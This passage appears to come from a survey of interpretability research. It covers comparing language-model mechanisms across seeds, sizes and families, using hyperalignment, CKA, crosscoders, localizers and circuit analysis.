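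For claims about averages, the number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. Sellam and colleagues used their 25 BERT models in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between the system's preferences and the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of one model could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

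They then gave each model extra training on text with swapped gender pronouns, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Comparing each model with itself before and after this training cancelled out much of the variation between seeds. The same design would suit a test of whether a change to training alters a circuit.

This pairing was impossible for the 25 new models trained from scratch on the altered text. Their average correlation was 0.06 lower than that of the models with extra training, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Accounting only for differences between seeds would have made it look significant (p = 0.005). Accounting only for the choice of occupations gave p = 0.053, so the 60 occupations were the larger source of uncertainty, and adding more occupations would probably have helped more than training more models.

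## Comparing mechanisms across model families

Models from different families have no common set of parts. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, while Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096. Their vocabularies differ too, so a word that is one token in one model may be two in the other. Researchers who compare families therefore have to match parts by how they respond or what they do. Brain researchers have used this kind of matching, called functional alignment, for years.

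### Matching brains by their responses

A functional localizer uses one contrast to find one kind of region in each person, while hyperalignment matches whole patterns of response across people. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method with scans of 21 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The analysis used 1,000 voxels from the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that includes the fusiform face area.

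Each person's scan gives a table, X, with a row for every moment of the film and a column for every voxel. Everyone saw the same film, so the rows of two people's tables match. The columns may not, because the same voxel can respond to different things in different people. Hyperalignment looks for the rotation R that brings one person's table as close as possible to another's, Y:

minimise ‖XR − Y‖²

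The double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all entries. R may also include reflections.

In a small example, Anna and Ben each have two voxels:

| | Anna, voxel 1 | Anna, voxel 2 | Ben, voxel 1 | Ben, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Houses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0.8 | 0.3 | not yet scanned | not yet scanned |

Averaging voxel by voxel gives 0.5 for both faces and houses in both voxels, so the difference between faces and houses disappears. The best R swaps Anna's two columns, which makes the tables match. The same R also predicts that Ben's voxels will respond to dogs with strengths of 0.3 and 0.8, which a new scan can test. In real data, each aligned column is a weighted mixture of many voxels.

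With more than two people, hyperalignment aligns the second person to the first, the third to the average of those two, and so on, then realigns everyone to the group average. It still uses averaging, but only after matching people by function.

Haxby and colleagues fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested them on the other. They took one person's response to an 18-second segment and checked whether it resembled other people's average response to that segment more than their responses to over 1,000 others. They also applied rotations fitted on the whole film to two experiments with still pictures:

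| What the researchers decoded | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | 32.0% | 70.6% | – |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's data identified the pictures about as well as one trained on the person's own data. This comparison slightly favours the group, because several people provide more training examples than one. Rotations fitted on the still pictures worked for the picture experiment but not for the film, because a few categories of picture evoke only a small part of the patterns this region can produce.

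The method keeps each person's individual layout in R. *Hyperalignment*, a later review by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), describes reversing the rotation to predict where a new person's face-selective regions lie, using only other people's localizer scans. In several visual areas, the predicted maps had local correlations above 0.80 with maps from the person's own localizer.

### How a match can mislead

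A flexible enough mapping can match one model's vectors to almost any others. Suppose a researcher runs 500 sentences through two models, records a 4,096-number vector per sentence from each, and looks for weights that turn the first model's vectors into the second's. The mapping has 4,096 adjustable weights for each number it predicts, but only 500 values to fit. A perfect fit therefore almost always exists, even if random numbers replace the second model's vectors.

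A rotation is stricter because it preserves the distances between patterns. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, so it can also fit noise. The main protection is testing on held-out data, as Haxby and colleagues did. Researchers can also shuffle the pairing of sentences between the two models and repeat the whole analysis to measure how much agreement the method produces without any real correspondence.

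The opposite risk is that a mapping erases a real difference. One model might strongly encode whether a sentence is in the past tense and use that information, while another encodes it only weakly and doesn't use it. A mapping that can stretch the data may amplify the weak signal a hundredfold, making the models appear to match well. A rotation cannot stretch the data, so the difference would remain visible. Removing the tense information from each model separately would show whether that model uses it.

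A mapping strict enough to provide these protections can miss real correspondences. The 2020 review reports that methods that mostly preserve distances tend to work better on new data, although relaxing the constraint slightly can help. Rotations also need the same number of dimensions on both sides, so researchers have to pad or compress the vectors when models have different widths.

### Comparing similarities instead of parts

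Representational similarity measures avoid the mapping. The researcher gives both models the same items and compares which items each model represents as similar, as Mehrer and colleagues did with image networks. The distances between items do not depend on the number or order of a model's dimensions.

One common measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). If X and Y contain two models' vectors for the same items, with each column's mean subtracted, then

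CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

It equals 1 when the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k items closest to each item in each model and calculates the share that appears in both lists.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For random data with n items and d dimensions in each model, linear CKA is about d / (n + d), so unrelated data with 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.8. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, and does not depend on d. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is about 0.01.

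A second problem is that comparisons between deeper models have more chances to produce a high score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling the items in one model many times and repeating the entire search for the best layers each time. They find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescale the real score s:

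corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

They set negative results to 0. If unrelated data often reach 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models had representations that were more similar to those of image models.

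Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of image and language models and 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' ability. The correction reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a distance based on the same kind of rotation as hyperalignment, but it stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and described this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

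*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours compares small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all the items and depends on numerical similarities. The paper added a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins the items into the network with the smallest total link length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with ability after correction.

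The result supports convergence beyond small neighbourhoods, but less strongly than it might seem, because part of the overlap repeats the earlier finding about neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree too, giving each link a weight of

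exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. Here τ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. The rise with ability weakened as they made τ smaller. Two lengths that differ by 10% get a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 but almost 0 when τ is 0.01, the study's middle setting. Even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37 at that setting. The weaker trend therefore shows that models do not converge on exact distances, but they could still agree on them roughly.

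#### Similar representations, different calculations

All these comparisons pair language models with models of images or video, so they do not directly test whether two families of language models converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. It recommends analysing how models use their representations in tasks.

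Even a perfect match between two models' representations would not show that they use the same mechanism. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both place numbers around a circle but add them differently. Conversely, two models may use the same algorithm for a task but have a lower similarity score because their vectors also store different information unrelated to the task.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. A researcher can fit a mapping between two models, translate an internal state from the first, and insert it into the second. If the second model's answer changes as predicted, that model can use the translated information, but the two models may still have calculated it in different ways.

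### Feature dictionaries for several models

Researchers can also look for individual features that models share. In 2024, a team at Anthropic described the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can read several models at once. Leaving out constant terms, a crosscoder for two models works like this:

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂)

â₁ = D₁f and â₂ = D₂f

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' internal vectors for the same text, and f is a single list of feature activations. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The matrices E₁ and E₂ detect features, and D₁ and D₂ rebuild each model's vector from those features. Because each model has its own matrices, the models can have different widths, but the researcher still has to line up their tokens.

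In a crosscoder, every feature has one writing vector per model. A feature for legal language counts as shared if its writing vectors have length 1 in both models, and as specific to the first model if the lengths are 1 and 0.

Training can make a feature look shared or model-specific when it isn't. Because training rewards the crosscoder for using few features, two different features that tend to be active on the same texts may merge into one that looks shared. Julian Minder and colleagues found the opposite error in 2025 when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B. The usual penalty on feature activity could shrink a shared feature's writing vector to zero in one model, which made the feature look specific to the other. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features reduced the problem.

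As with autoencoders, researchers need a baseline, and they can get one by training a crosscoder on two copies of the same model trained from different random seeds. A shared dictionary alone shows only that both models represent something similar on the same texts. Researchers could test whether both models use a shared feature in the same way by changing it in each model and comparing the effects on their answers.

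### The language localizer in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the sentence and nonword localizer from brain research to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords and recorded the activation of every unit, meaning each number in a layer's output. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to rank the units by how consistently their activation was larger for sentences than for nonword lists, and usually kept the top 1%.

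The method can select units anywhere in the model, so it needs no anatomical search area. Because it always selects 1% of the units, the researchers tested the selected units on new stimuli. On average, the units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with nonsense words, and least to scrambled nonsense words. Language regions in the brain show a similar pattern. The units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences.

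The researchers then set the selected units to zero in ten models. Zeroing 0.125% of units, or about 164 in the example above, reduced scores on three language benchmarks with a standardised effect of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. When they zeroed 1%, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced nonsense.

In people, damage to the language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show this separation in models, because a model that cannot process text cannot read an arithmetic problem either.

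#### Are the language units just outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, proposed another explanation, that the localizer may have selected outlier neurons. Language models contain a few of these neurons, whose values can be 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so setting them to zero would cause severe damage whether or not the neurons had anything to do with language.

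Hanna and colleagues argue that the localizer tends to pick outliers because it compares activation sizes. However, scale alone does not affect selection. Multiplying a unit's values by 20 increases both the difference between conditions and its standard error 20-fold, so the t-value stays the same. But the localizer would still select an outlier whose activation differs consistently between sentences and nonwords, and the random control would rarely include one. Outliers could therefore still explain the ablation results.

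A better control would remove units that have equally large activations but do not distinguish sentences from nonwords. Replacing activations with their average, or with values from another prompt, would disturb the rest of the model less than setting them to zero. If removing the language units still caused much more damage, outliers would be an unlikely explanation.

#### Theory of mind

The localizer has worked less consistently for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in difficult reasoning and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. They tested ten models for each ability and found evidence of specialised units for reasoning in three and for theory of mind in four. Averaging over all ten could make every model look weakly specialised.

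*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including five that also process images. Removing the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active units. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units reduced performance more than removing the selected ones. Removing units selected by the mathematics localizer also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than removing units selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

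The theory-of-mind localizer had only ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. This is enough for people, but the two sets of stories may also differ in other ways that a language model picks up. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) therefore used GPT-5 to write 100 new examples for each condition. They tested eight versions of the localizer in 20 models from four families.

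When results were pooled across all models and localizers, removing the selected units harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the same number of unselective units. It also harmed pragmatic reasoning, such as understanding irony. But removing the unselective units did roughly three quarters as much damage in both cases. For only three of the eight localizers did removing the selected units do clearly or marginally more damage than removing the unselective ones, and the results did not establish that pragmatic reasoning suffered more than general language ability.

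These results are modest evidence that models use some of the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics. They do not show that the units are dedicated to social reasoning, since removing them also impaired the models' ability to track objects. The concern about outliers applies here too, because the researchers removed units by setting them to zero.

#### The brain as a common reference

Another way to compare families is to match each one to the same brain data. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, reduced the activity of neurons in BERT and three Llama models to 64 patterns per model. They then used the patterns to predict the brain activity of 59 people listening to a story, and found that all four models' patterns predicted activity in similar brain networks.

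This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change anything in the models. They also tested each location across all 59 people and named the networks from a standard group atlas. Two models could therefore match the same average brain network without resembling each other or any individual listener's network.

### Circuits across sizes and families

In an early study of circuits across model sizes, Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for several simple tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components for a task emerged after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads could take over from one another during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same algorithm often appeared in models of other sizes, though larger models tended to have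 larger circuits. These results cover only one family, whose models share a design and training data.

Hanna and colleagues extended the work to models from five families: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. They found circuits for ten tasks in each model, keeping the smallest set of edges that reached at least 85% faithfulness. Five "formal" tasks tested grammar and word meaning, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". Five "functional" tasks required other abilities, such as tracking which box contains an apple or naming a country's capital.

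The researchers compared the ten circuits with one another within each model, then asked whether formal circuits resembled each other more than functional ones, so they did not need to match edges across families. This works like a representational similarity measure, with tasks in place of sentences.

Averaged over the five models, the median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of the edges would overlap by about 0.01, so the circuits overlapped more than chance would predict, but they did not form a single language network. The division was clearer in transfer tests, where both formal and functional circuits worked better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

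The averages could hide a family in which the formal tasks share most of a circuit. Whether tasks appear to share parts also depends on what researchers count as a part. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer that compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found common units for different kinds of agreement. But its tasks were more alike than the five formal tasks, and two circuits with the same units can connect them differently.

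Other recent studies cover several families without comparing their mechanisms directly. CircuitKIT's tests measured how stable circuits were within each model. De Varda and colleagues came closer by finding a numeric circuit in each of their 13 models, but their results do not show that these circuits perform the same calculation.

#### What remains untested in the largest models

Most circuit evidence comes from small open models. Hanna and colleagues chose models with 2 to 8 billion parameters because these were the largest their methods could handle. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama-3 70B has five times as many attention heads as Llama-3 8B, so it has about 25 times as many pairs of heads.

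Two studies are partial exceptions. Anthropic's attribution graphs describe a commercial model, but they cover only that model and only selected prompts. Jamaa and colleagues removed units from models with up to 90 billion parameters, but this shows only whether a model depends on those units, not how they work together.

So nobody has shown that the largest models from different developers use the same mechanisms, even for simple tasks. Mechanisms could become more alike as models grow, as the convergence hypothesis might suggest, or larger models could have room for more ways of doing the same task. Results from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters are not enough to determine which happens.

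The usual tasks are also narrow. In most, the model answers in its next token, whereas large models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A circuit for one token does not explain how thousands of earlier tokens affected the result. Hanna and colleagues also studied only base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into assistants. They expect similar circuits after that training but did not test this.

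Developers have the weights of their own largest models but not those of their competitors. Comparing these models directly would require several companies to run the same prompts and interventions and share the results.
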